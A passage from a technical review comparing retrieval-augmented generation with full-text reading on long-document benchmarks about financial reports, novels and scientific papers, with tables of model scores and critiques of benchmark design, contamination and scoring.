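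Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, either the full text or 5, 10, 30 or 50 retrieved chunks. They used two embedding models for retrieval, so the table gives ranges.

| Input | GPT-4o: average score | GPT-4o: perfect rate | Qwen2-72B: average score | Qwen2-72B: perfect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 53.5 | 26% | 43.3 | 15% |
| 5 chunks | 32.9–34.0 | 11–13% | 33.2–34.2 | 10–12% |
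| 10 chunks | 38.7–38.8 | 14–15% | 36.9–37.5 | 13–14% |
| 30 chunks | 44.6–45.7 | 18–21% | 40.9–43.0 | 16–18% |
| 50 chunks | 42.7–46.5 | 18–21% | 40.5–40.9 | 16–17% |

The poor result with five chunks was inevitable, because each chunk comes from one document and the average case has eleven. Wang and colleagues counted how often the retrieved chunks included at least one from every document in the financial cases. This happened for about 20 percent of the questions with 10 chunks and for 58 to 64 percent with 50. The share of questions with complete evidence must be even lower, because a chunk from the right document may not contain the needed figure. Locating questions are an exception, since they need only one document. A retriever that took a few chunks from each document would solve the coverage problem, but this one ranked all chunks in a single list.

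Wang and colleagues conclude that RAG seriously hurts performance on tasks that need a comprehensive view, which holds when it retrieves five chunks. But with the best of the eight RAG settings for each task, GPT-4o came within 3 points of its full-text score on comparison (47.6 against 50.5) and within 2 on clustering (42.6 against 44.3). The gap stayed wide only for chains of reasoning (42.0 against 58.0). RAG sometimes scored higher on locating questions, where Qwen2-72B got 69.2 with ten chunks and 54.2 with the full text. In the longest group, where GPT-4o's full-text input lacked whole documents, GPT-4o scored up to 58.0 on locating questions with RAG and 36.8 without.

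Missing documents may not explain all of RAG's deficit. The texts in Loong's shortest group average 37,800 tokens. If the chunk size of 1,024 in this test refers to tokens, as it usually does, 50 chunks come to 51,200 tokens, more than an average text in that group. GPT-4o would then have received nearly everything, yet it scored only 46.8 to 50.6 with 50 chunks, against 70.4 with the full text. On locating questions its score fell from 85.7 to about 54. The retrieved chunks had lost the order of the text and probably the document labels. Many of the gold answers on court judgments are labels such as "Judgment Document 5", which the chunks may lack, as with LaRA's numbered papers. If missing labels are the cause, a system that stores each chunk with its document's title could close part of Loong's gap.

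### Why UDA and LaRA disagree about financial reports

Hui and colleagues compared RAG with reading the full text on 600 documents, with one question each. The RAG system gave the model five segments of about 500 words. With GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading model of late 2023, RAG scored 43.4 against 37.4 for the full text on one set of financial questions and 46.3 against 36.9 on the other. On papers and Wikipedia pages, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other. When a model judge rescored the answers, RAG also led by 6.5 points on questions about tables in papers. With Qwen-1.5-7B, the small model in the test, RAG scored 21.0 on the first financial set against 3.0 for the full text.

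In LaRA, Li and colleagues found the opposite. Full text had a clear advantage over retrieval on papers and financial statements and a smaller one on novels.

Hui and colleagues attribute their result to the length of annual reports, which makes it hard for a model to find a figure and calculate with it. In one example, the model had to work out what percentage of contractual obligations was due to maturities of long-term debt. Qwen-1.5-7B answered 33 percent in the long-context setting. With RAG, it found the figures 690 million and 1,416 million and correctly answered 49 percent.

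The age of the models explains some of this. GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen-1.5 are a generation older than the models in LaRA, and the ability to use long inputs improved quickly in between. The length of the reports probably matters more. UDA's financial reports average about 77,000 words, which is some 115,000 tokens at the rate Hui and colleagues give (100,000 words to more than 150,000 tokens). This nearly fills GPT-4-Turbo's window, so a good many reports must have exceeded it. It is more than three times Qwen-1.5-7B's window of 32,000 tokens, so that model's long-context results on financial reports must come almost entirely from the fallback with 30 retrieved segments. Its scores of 3.0 and 21.0 therefore compare RAG with 30 segments to RAG with five, and are not evidence about reading a report in full. The difference fits the later finding in LaRA that too many chunks hurt a 7-billion-parameter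 model.

The questions may also favor retrieval, because the full report can contain a second reasonable figure, as with the question about cash dividends. The model doesn't have to choose between figures if the retriever returns the original table and nothing else that fits.

UDA's samples are small. If its 600 questions were split evenly, each of its six parts had about 100, so a 6-point lead is about six questions. RAG's lead with GPT-4-Turbo on financial reports could therefore be partly chance. LaRA's result is the better guide to how a model handles a complete report, because all its reports fit in the context window and its models are newer.

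### Where the answer sits in the text

When models read a long text in full, they tend to use information near the beginning and end better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle" that retrieval mostly avoids. Because LaRA's answers are spread evenly through its texts, Li and colleagues could compare accuracy by position. They divided the shorter texts into 5 zones and the longer ones into 10 for location questions, and into 3 and 6 zones respectively for reasoning questions. They left out the academic papers, which their program had split differently.

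With full text, accuracy dropped as the answer came closer to the center of the document. The drop was largest for weaker models such as Qwen-2.5-7B. With RAG, there was no clear connection between position and accuracy. This is to be expected, since the retriever ranks chunks by content regardless of position, and the model then reads only a few thousand tokens.

A benchmark whose answers cluster near the beginning and end of its documents will therefore overstate how well full-text reading works. This can easily happen by accident, because annual reports open with a business summary and papers with an abstract, and a question writer short of time will read those first.

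### The same comparison with models from 2025

In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated LaRA's comparison on 478 LaRA questions, as a baseline for a program that chooses between RAG and full text before the model answers. Li is also the lead author of LaRA, so the rerun is not independent. They kept the five chunks of 600 tokens but added a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results. They scored answers from 0 to 4 because right-or-wrong marking did not distinguish superficial answers from complete ones. They also ran all 503 multiple-choice questions of LongBench v2 with 5, 7 and 10 chunks. The table shows average scores on LaRA and the percentage of correct answers on LongBench v2. Of the models in the table, only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering.

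| Model | LaRA, full text | LaRA, 5 chunks | LongBench v2, full text | LongBench v2, 5 chunks | LongBench v2, 10 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.98 | 3.13 | 40 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.37 | 3.18 | 40 | 39 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.46 | 3.32 | 46 | 42 | 48 |
| Qwen-Max | 3.36 | 3.20 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.44 | 3.38 | 53 | 45 | 49 |

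As on LaRA, the better method depends on the strength of the model. The smallest model did much better with RAG, and on LaRA full text becomes the better method somewhere between 8 and 30 billion parameters. For the larger models, full text has a small advantage, between 0.06 and 0.19 on a scale that goes up to 4, and it comes from a minority of the questions. For the four largest models, full text scored higher than five chunks on 34 to 40 percent of the questions, and RAG did as well or better on the rest. By Chen and colleagues' figures, a full-text answer on 100,000 tokens costs about $0.028 with Qwen3-235B, roughly 37 times as much as an answer from five chunks.

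The number of chunks also mattered on LongBench v2. Qwen-Max scored 8 points lower with five chunks than with the full text, but the same with ten. Increasing the number to ten also moved RAG ahead of full text for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. Leads of 2 or 3 points mean little, since one point is about five questions, but RAG gained on full text for every model except the smallest. Models that reason before answering benefited more from the full text. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 4 points lower with ten chunks than with the full text. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-235B scored 52 percent with the full text and 45 percent with ten chunks.

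These models date from January to July 2025, well over a year before the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend holds, stronger models will lose less accuracy by reading everything, and the case for RAG on a single document that fits in the context window will depend more on cost than on accuracy. A stronger model would not solve Loong's coverage problem, because no language model can compare eleven reports using passages from only five.

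## Question answering over novels

*Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) includes a test question about Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty*: which cough recurs, and what does it come to mean? The cough is that of a mare called Ginger. The narrator hears it in a burning stable in chapter 16, after a hard season of hunting in chapter 24, and on a London cab stand in chapter 40, by which time she is a ruined horse. The first version of the paper's retrieval system fetched six passages from five other chapters and answered about Jerry, a cab driver who also has a cough.

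Questions about novels can be difficult because the evidence is spread across distant chapters. CrossChapterQA has 1,853 questions that need evidence from more than one chapter, and the first and last chapters needed for a typical question are about half a book apart. A system that retrieves only the few passages most similar to the question tends to take them all from a single chapter. Changes in characters' names add to the difficulty. The horse who narrates *Black Beauty* is called Darkie, Black Beauty, Black Auster, Jack, Blackie and Old Crony at different times.

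Fiction also shows events without commentary and relies on the reader to connect them (Ou and Lapata, 2026, *Storyline Trees*). For many questions, no sentence in the book states the answer, so even a perfect search returns only evidence to reason from. Headings and table labels can guide a search through a filing, but chapter breaks are less useful for searching a novel because novelists often choose them for pace or length.

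### What the benchmarks ask

NarrativeQA's question writers worked from plot summaries, so they asked mostly about main events. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on about 100 of these questions. The model scored 27.1 with summaries of the retrieved passages and 23.9 with the passages themselves. With so few questions the gap could be chance, but the fine detail of the text evidently gave little help.

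∞Bench has 229 English multiple-choice questions on 58 books, with the names of key characters changed. The books are very long, but most of the questions depend on only a short part of the text. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the most useful passage for each question, selected using the correct answer, it scored 84 percent on their sample. With twenty passages, it scored 85 percent.

For *NovelQA* (2024), Wang, Ning and colleagues recruited mainly English literature students, who chose novels they already knew. Half of the questions follow templates that target information spread over several chapters and small details that don't matter to the theme, both of which the team had seen GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 handle poorly. One question asks, "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" GPT-4 answered 64 percent of the single-passage questions correctly and 33 percent of those that combine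 chapters. Part of that gap may exist because the test program cut novels from the end to fit the model's context window, so GPT-4 never saw the last chapters of the longer books.

NoCha uses claims instead of questions. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of 67 novels write 1,001 pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. A model judges each statement separately and gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing earns 25 percent. In an example on the project's website, from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the supposed key is the cure for a poison. A search for "key" and "portal" may well miss the passage that reveals this.

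Second readers got 148 of 152 labels right. On a sample of 121 pairs, annotators judged that 48 percent require reasoning over the whole book and only 12 percent can be settled from a sentence or two. GPT-4o, the best model of mid-2024, got 58.2 percent of 354 shared pairs right when given the full text. Its accuracy fell to 51.0 percent with the 50 best-matching excerpts (about 14,000 words) and to 28.9 percent, barely above chance, with five excerpts.

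PRELUDE tests whether a system can tell if an invented backstory fits a novel. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote 795 of these prequels for 40 characters in 13 books, and people who had read the books several times labeled each prequel. One sends Faria, from *The Count of Monte Cristo*, to Goa as a Jesuit, where he studies an Indian medical text that prepares him for his expertise in toxicology. The annotators rejected it on the ground that Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. No passage states this, so a retriever has no text to find. On 100 prequels, people were right 82 percent of the time. The best systems of 2025 reached 69 percent. When annotators also required sound reasoning, the systems they checked fell to between 43 and 51 percent, while people fell to 79 percent.

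### Models that already know the book

Most of these novels, and a great deal of writing about them, are in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. The standard check is a closed-book test, in which the model answers the questions without seeing the documents. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on about 100 questions from each of several benchmarks, and also tested it with up to 10,000 tokens of retrieved passages. DetectiveQA consists of questions about detective novels. The NoCha sample comes from that benchmark's public part, which uses classic novels. Each NoCha claim counts separately here, so chance is 50 percent.

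| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4o, no book | GPT-4o, retrieved passages | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench (multiple choice) | 25.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | Near 100 |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 23.9 | 64.3 |
| NoCha (public part) | 50.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |

On ∞Bench, GPT-4o scored about as well without the book as it did with truncated texts in Li and colleagues' test (76.0 percent). On NarrativeQA and the public part of NoCha, it did better without the book than with passages from it, probably because the passages made it rely less on what it remembered. A RAG score on these benchmarks therefore depends partly on whether the model relies on the passages or its memory.

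One remedy is to use recent books. Of NoCha's 67 novels, 63 appeared in 2023 or 2024, and Karpinska and colleagues keep those texts private. A novel from 2023 is no longer new to a model trained in 2026, so the benchmark needs newer books to keep working.

Another remedy is to change the characters' names, as ∞Bench does. Li and colleagues found that some of the replacements had failed, so some questions used names that don't appear in the text, which makes them impossible to answer by reading. Changing the names may also fail to hide which book it is. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, it recognized the originals and identified which names had changed.

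Li and colleagues replaced the characters' names in LaRA's novels in three stages. A program cut each novel into pieces of about 500 tokens, and GPT-4o listed the names of people in each piece, including titles and nicknames. The program then merged the lists. Finally, GPT-4o received the merged list and the novel's title, decided which names belonged to the same person, and gave each person one invented name. GPT-4o also wrote the questions with the new names, so they matched the text.

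This avoids ∞Bench's errors but can make the novel easier to search than the original. If "Voldemort" and "the Dark Lord" both become the same invented name, a keyword search for that name finds every scene that used either one. The last step works only because GPT-4o knows these novels well enough to match the aliases from the title alone. A model that knows a book that well may still recognize it, since the plot and places stay the same. A closed-book test on the altered questions would show how much the new names help prevent this.

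### SagaScale

Du and colleagues dealt with contamination by deleting every question that a leading model could answer from memory. For SagaScale they collected 77 English and 26 Chinese novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from sections of each novel's page on Wikipedia, or on its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, and matching passages from the book. The page gave the model an overview of the plot that LaRA's isolated segments lack, but the systems being tested are given only the novel.

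A model with web search then checked each answer, and a program dropped questions whose keywords returned very few Google results. Finally, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to answer the questions without the book, and any question that at least one of them answered correctly was removed. This last filter removed most of the discarded questions. Of the 11,584 questions generated, 1,124 remained.

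Du and colleagues read 100 of the remaining questions and found all of them answerable and 95 fully correct. With this sample size, the true share of faulty items could be as high as 11 percent. One published example asks how Toad escapes after confessing to an engine driver and names *Oliver Twist* as the source, but the scene is in *The Wind in the Willows*. If the mistake is in the data and not just in the figure, a system given the full text would have received the wrong novel.

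The best closed-book score on the final set was 11.7 percent, from OpenAI's o1, which wasn't one of the four filter models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a filter model and still scored 10.4 percent on questions it had earlier failed, so one attempt per model evidently doesn't catch every question the model can answer from memory.

The filter removes questions about famous plot points, which are what people most often ask about. It also tends to keep questions with wrong gold answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as having failed. If one sound question in ten passes the filter and every faulty one does, a fault rate of 0.5 percent before the filter becomes about 5 percent after it, the rate Du and colleagues found in their sample. Checking the answers again after the filter would remove many of the faulty questions.

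Du and colleagues tested 12 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 16 settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The rows for the two window sizes are recalculated from the published scores.

| Settings and questions | Simple RAG | Agentic retrieval | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 settings, all questions | 48.1 | 55.8 | 27.7 |
| 14 settings, only books that fit | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 |
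| Of these, 9 with windows of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens | 53.3 | 59.7 | 59.1 |
| Of these, 5 with windows of 1 million tokens | 48.0 | 55.1 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all questions | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

The 27.7 percent for full text is a poor measure of how well the models read, because Du and colleagues counted a question as a failure whenever the book exceeded the model's window. Most of the books were too long for models with windows of up to 200,000 tokens. On the books that fit, full text beat agentic retrieval by 4.4 points on average, and that lead came entirely from the models with million-token windows.

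A formatting problem may have lowered the full-text scores of the models with smaller context windows. The prompt required each answer to be inside a pair of tags, but in the full-text runs o1 omitted or garbled the tags 31 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 26 percent. If the scoring program marked those answers wrong, as seems likely, o1's score of 51.7 percent means that 75 percent of its readable answers were correct.

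The simple RAG system gave the model only three chunks of 512 tokens, about 0.6 percent of a 250,000-token novel. The agent could search up to eight times and receive three chunks each time, so some of its 7.7-point lead may come from reading more text. LaRA found that a strong model kept improving up to 30 chunks, which suggests that 48.1 percent underestimates what one-pass retrieval can do.

With only three chunks, model quality made little difference. Simple RAG scores ranged from 43.5 to 52.3 percent across all 16 settings, and on two-thirds of the questions the models were either all right or all wrong, as expected when the retrieved text decides the outcome. With agentic retrieval, scores ranged from 40.3 to 64.8 percent, and the models were all right or all wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Of the questions that every model got wrong with simple RAG, 72.6 percent were answered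 correctly by at least one agent.

An agent must also know when to stop. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which each round of searching leads to a correct answer with probability *a*, a wrong answer with probability *e*, and otherwise another search. With no limit on the number of rounds, the agent's accuracy is

a ÷ (a + e).

If *a* is 0.2, an agent that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.05 per round eventually answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and one that does so with probability 0.2 answers 50 percent correctly. In simple RAG, which has a single round, both would score 20 percent. The formula assumes that searches are independent of one another, which isn't true of real searches. Even so, models that gave fewer wrong answers in simple RAG, and more often responded that they couldn't answer, tended to do better as agents.

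### Passages in document order

Retrieval systems usually present passages in order of relevance, so passages from a novel can appear out of sequence. The system in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) splits the text into chunks of at most 100 tokens, ranks them by embedding similarity to the question, takes the highest-ranked chunks until it reaches a token budget, and then sorts those chunks into the order of the book.

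One study compared placing retrieved passages in document order with two multistage pipelines, RAPTOR and ReadAgent. RAPTOR clusters chunks and summarizes each cluster, then repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree, and retrieves from all its levels. ReadAgent has a model condense each page into a short note, then uses the notes to decide which pages to reread. On ∞Bench, with GPT-4o and 30,000 tokens of passages, document order scored 93.1 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for relevance order. With more than 5,000 tokens, document order beat the two pipelines by 2 to 8 points. On NarrativeQA, with GPT-4o-mini, it did better than ReadAgent while using a third of the tokens.

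QuALITY is a multiple-choice benchmark on texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, with 2,086 questions in the part used here. Retrieval again worked best when the passages were kept in document order, but GPT-4o scored higher, at 91.2 percent, when it read the whole text, so there is little reason to leave anything out of texts this short.

Book order's lead over relevance order on ∞Bench is about 12 of 229 questions, and GPT-4o answers most of the benchmark's questions correctly without the book. The agreement across three benchmarks is better evidence than any one score. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on PRELUDE, where sorting GPT-4o's 40 passages into book order lowered its score from 62.9 to 60.1. A possible reason is that relevance order puts the best passage first, where models use it well, while book order may put it in the middle, where they use it less well. Anyone building such a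 system can easily test both orders, since the retrieved passages are the same.

### Results from 2026

Newer systems try to recover the structure of a novel's plot before searching the text. Ou and Lapata have a model divide each novel into scenes, which end when the time, place or focus changes, and build a tree that runs from broad themes down to single storylines. In each of up to ten rounds, the model reads the tree and the scenes found so far, then either answers the question or names a storyline to search next. With two Qwen3 models, this method beat full-text reading and agents that work on ordinary chunks, on DetectiveQA, NovelQA and a cleaned version of NarrativeQA. *Narrative World Model* (2026) stores characters and their relations in a graph. With Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers, it correctly answered 89.8 percent of questions that span chapters, compared with 57.4 percent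 for Graphiti, another graph-based memory.

NarrativeQA scores are hard to compare across papers. *SAG* (2026) reports that a system linking events to the people and things in them matched the gold answer exactly on 12.3 percent of questions, compared with 6.5 percent for HippoRAG 2, an earlier graph-based system. Yet Li and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 percent on NarrativeQA, which they take as a sign of contamination. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the *SAG* figures are useful only for comparing the two systems in that test.

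CrossChapterQA (November 2026) lists the chapters that each question needs, so Sumit and colleagues could measure recall, the share of those chapters that appeared in the retrieved passages. They redesigned their system four times, using 80 questions on *Black Beauty*. A model judge flagged answers whose main point was wrong.

| Version | Main change | Recall | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
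| 1 | One ranking of passages per question | 0.34 | 35% |
| 2 | Splits the question; at most two passages per chapter | 0.52 | 22% |
| 3 | A model checks each passage and can reject it | 0.69 | 40% |
| 4 | Searches for the question's own words; places reserved for each part | 0.72 | 30% |
| 4b | Restores the summaries used in version 2 | 0.71 | 21% |

Version 3 found far more of the right chapters than version 2 but also gave many more wrong answers. Its checking step threw out correct evidence when the book's wording differed from the question's, and 16 of its 31 flagged answers contained "not found". Version 4 lost the overview of the book that interpretive questions need. The final version had about the same share of flagged answers as version 2 but cost more per answer, so on this book most of the gain came from splitting the question and limiting the passages per chapter.

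Sumit and colleagues ran the final version on the questions about the other 13 books that version 1 had got wrong, and recall rose from 0.36 to 0.79. Some rise was likely anyway, because they had picked questions on which version 1 did badly. Ten people rated the final answers to all 191 such questions, including those on *Black Beauty*, at 6.5 out of 10 on average.

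## Question answering over academic papers

To collect realistic questions for QASPER, Dasigi and colleagues showed 25 people who work in language processing the title and abstract of a paper and had them write down what else they wanted to know. Another 51 people read the full papers, wrote the answers and marked the supporting paragraphs. The question writers had not seen the full text, so they could not copy its wording or be sure that it held an answer. About 10 percent of the questions had no answer in the paper, including "What language are the captions in?"

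QASPER scores answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a gold answer, on a scale up to 100. People's answers scored 60.9 when compared with one another. The best model of 2021 scored 33.6 with the full paper, while another model scored 61.4 when given only the paragraphs marked as evidence. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the evidence.

QASPER has become less difficult for RAG systems because its papers are so short that the chunks a system now retrieves can contain most or all of the text. A tie between RAG and full-text reading on QASPER is therefore uninformative. QASPER still tests search within a paper. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 ranked a gold passage first for only 22.7 percent of 4,303 questions.

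Some later suites, such as LaRA and Loong, combine papers to lengthen the input. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) mixes each QASPER paper with ten others. Other benchmark builders looked for harder questions.

### Questions from peer reviewers

*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) takes its questions from peer reviews, in which reviewers ask about what a paper leaves unclear. The team collected 17,910 sentences ending in a question mark from published reviews, mostly of machine learning and natural language processing papers. A language model rewrote each question so that it made sense outside the review, and the team discarded about 30 percent. They then emailed the papers' authors, who answered 579 questions on 208 papers and marked the evidence for their answers.

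The authors flagged 112 questions as unanswerable. This can happen when authors answer a reviewer in their correspondence but don't add the answer to the published paper. These questions are more natural than LaRA's, which GPT-4o wrote to look answerable.

PeerQA gives each system the right paper, so it tests retrieval only within that paper. The papers average 11,723 tokens, more than twice the length of QASPER's but still short. The best retriever placed 68.5 percent of the relevant paragraphs in its top ten, against 63.9 percent for BM25. Most of the five language models, all from 2023 and 2024, answered better from retrieved paragraphs than from the full paper. The exception was GPT-4o, the strongest of them, whose correctness score rose as it received more text. This matches the pattern in LaRA.

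The answer scores are a rough measure of correctness. Baumgärtner and colleagues read the 80 lowest-scoring answers that GPT-3.5 had written from the gold evidence and judged 35 of them correct.

### Finding the paper first

To answer a question in LitQA2, a system must find the relevant paper itself. For *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues had experts write 248 multiple-choice questions on biology. Each answer had to be in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in only one paper in the literature. The team dropped any question that an AI system or a person could answer from another source. A program can therefore check whether a system cited the right paper.

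The collection to search is the whole scientific literature, and a system may reply that it has insufficient information. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions it answers, and accuracy is the share among all questions, so

accuracy = precision × share of questions answered.

The original paper compared people with PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers, follows citations and summarizes passages before answering. The people had or were working toward a doctorate in biology or a related field, and had about a week and any online tools. The newer results come from *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a search tool for Europe PMC, a free index of more than 40 million life sciences records. The tool's builders removed the answer options and kept 91 questions. All figures are percentages, and the share of questions that people answered is calculated from the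 other two.

| Test | Answered | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 multiple-choice questions: people | 92 | 73.8 | 67.7 |
| 248 multiple-choice questions: PaperQA2 | 78 | 85.2 | 66.0 |
| 91 open questions: GPT-5.4 without search | 100 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 91 open questions: GPT-5.4 with web search | 92 | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| 91 open questions: GPT-5.4 with the Europe PMC tool | 96 | 82.6 | 78.9 |

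The word "superhuman" in the title of the 2024 PaperQA2 paper refers partly to precision. PaperQA2 was about as accurate as the human participants but declined more questions. The participants would probably have raised their precision too if they had skipped the questions they were least sure about.

GPT-5.4 scored 17.6 percent without search, so the questions still depend on finding the source. The tool beat web search by about eight questions. The comparison also favored the tool, because its builders kept only questions whose source paper is available in full in Europe PMC.

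Other tests restrict their questions in a similar way. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of research tasks with its own search tools, removed 114 of the 199 LitQA2 questions (57 percent) because its collection held only the abstracts of their source papers. LitQA2's answers are by design missing from the abstracts, so a system limited to that collection could not have looked them up. This left 75 questions for testing and 10 for development. Scores on such subsets overstate how well the same system would do for a user whose questions lead to paywalled papers.

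AstaBench also splits LitQA2 into two tasks, finding the source paper and answering the question. In *Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on both tasks, including their own, SAIL. These are four of the results, in percent.

| Model | Finding the paper | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 8.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 48.0 | 85.3 |
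| SAIL (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after further training) | 85.3 | 91.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

LongCat-2.0 has a higher answer score than GLM-5.2, but the answer scores probably count only the questions each model chose to answer. LongCat's score is exactly 93.75 percent, which is impossible with all 75 questions and requires 16, 32, 48 or 64. A model that answered 16 easy questions could therefore have the same score as one that answered 64. The search scores are a better guide to how these models handle literature.

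Scores also depend on how many papers the system has to search. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), testers loaded PaperQA2 with only the papers behind LitQA2's questions. Picking the right paper from a few hundred is much easier than finding it among millions. A successor, LitQA3, has 168 questions of the same type and is part of *LABBench2* (2026).

### Long answers with citations

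Answering a question such as how a treatment works may take ten papers and several paragraphs. *OpenScholar* (2024) introduced a system for writing such answers and a benchmark for testing them, ScholarQABench. Doctoral-level experts wrote the benchmark's broad questions. The system searches about 45 million papers.

With no single correct answer to check against, the main measure is citation F1. Suppose an answer contains ten statements that need a source and eight have suitable ones, so citation recall is 0.8. If 9 of its 12 citations are relevant and necessary, citation precision is 0.75. The score is the harmonic mean:

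F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.8) ÷ (0.75 + 0.8) = 0.77

The table shows citation F1, multiplied by 100, as listed in *EMBL AI Librarian*. The first three rows come from the OpenScholar team.

| System | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar's search | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| OpenScholar, 8 billion parameters | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar, 70 billion parameters | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GLM-5 with BM25 on OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 68.5 |
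| GLM-5 with the Europe PMC tool | 73.8 | 79.4 |

GLM-5 has about ten times as many parameters as the larger OpenScholar model, which probably explains most of its lead when it uses plain keyword search. Changing the search tool while keeping the same model added another 6.8 and 10.9 points, but it also changed the collection being searched.

Citation F1 does not measure whether an answer is complete. Recall penalizes only unsupported statements, so an answer that leaves out half of the relevant papers can still score 100. A separate model judge rates organization, coverage and relevance, but without a list of the papers the answer should have used. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test with such a list, the 19 original papers behind a published table of calcium-binding measurements. Over five attempts,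 GPT-5.5 in deep-research mode found an average of 38.9 percent of them, or about seven. Finding every relevant paper is evidently much harder than finding the one that holds a particular fact.

### Comparing papers and reconciling them

Comparison questions require a system to find several papers and the right passage in each. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents as typical a question about two methods for training robots to handle objects. The system must give the average improvement in success rate reported in each paper and the number of real-world tasks behind it. One paper reports 28 percent over twelve real-world tasks. The other gives two results in one sentence, 11.6 percent over twelve simulated tasks and 42.5 percent over four real-world tasks, so a system that retrieves both passages can still pick the wrong pair of numbers. Without being given the papers, ChatGPT,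 Claude and Gemini gave plausible figures, but only one of their twelve numbers was right.

LitTraceQA gives separate scores for finding the right papers, locating the evidence and answering the question, so a correct answer from the wrong paper doesn't count as full success. The public set has only 55 questions, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tested retrieval systems on it. A language model wrote their larger collection of 4,978 questions, and they say these questions still need human checking.

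The two robot papers don't contradict each other, because each measured its own method on its own tasks. QASPER, PeerQA and LitQA2 don't test whether a system can handle papers that do disagree, and ScholarQABench doesn't score this directly. In an example from Skarlinski and colleagues, a 2010 study found that colorectal cancer patients whose tumors had more of the protein LEF1 lived longer, and a 2011 study found the opposite. A system that retrieved only one of these studies would give a well-supported but misleading answer.

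To test whether a system can detect conflicts between papers, Skarlinski and colleagues turned LitQA2's answers into statements, half of them true and half false. A system built on PaperQA2 classified 73 percent correctly. This task is simpler than reconciling two real papers, because each false statement is contradicted by a known source. The team then ran the system on 93 biology papers and had experts judge some of the papers' claims using the same passages as the system, without seeing its reasoning. The experts agreed with one another on 75.5 percent of the claims and with the system on 60.4 percent. A gold answer is therefore less certain when papers disagree than when it is a number in a table.

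ProClaim-eval, a set of 419 claims about interactions between proteins, comes closest to a direct test. Experts judged whether the literature as a whole supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. In *EMBL AI Librarian*, a multistep agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the experts on 75 percent of the claims with its original search tools and on 80 percent with the Europe PMC tool. An OpenScholar agent running the same model matched them on 43 percent.

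### Figures, tables and equations

Many systems read papers as plain text, which can lose exactly the parts that hold the results. One gold answer in LitTraceQA contains the formula

z_t = √(ᾱ_t) z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

If text extraction drops the bars and the lines over the roots, the text a model receives doesn't show whether the second root covers only the 1 or the whole difference.

In QASPER, 13 percent of the questions need a table or figure. Annotators had to choose text as evidence whenever it was sufficient, so this is a fair estimate of the share that a system reading only running text would miss. Dasigi and colleagues left these questions out of their experiments, so their scores don't reflect those misses.

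PeerQA gives a measure of how much evidence is lost when text is extracted from PDFs. Authors marked evidence for 414 questions, but only 383 appear as answerable in the tests, probably because the program that converted the PDFs missed the marked passages for the other 31. The 7 percent or so lost this way covers missing text of every kind, including ordinary paragraphs.

LitQA2 is not very sensitive to how papers are parsed and chunked. Skarlinski and colleagues tried a more careful PDF parser and larger chunks, and neither significantly improved precision, accuracy or recall. They attribute this to the questions, which often need only a single passage. They also found informally that better parsing did matter for extracting data from tables.

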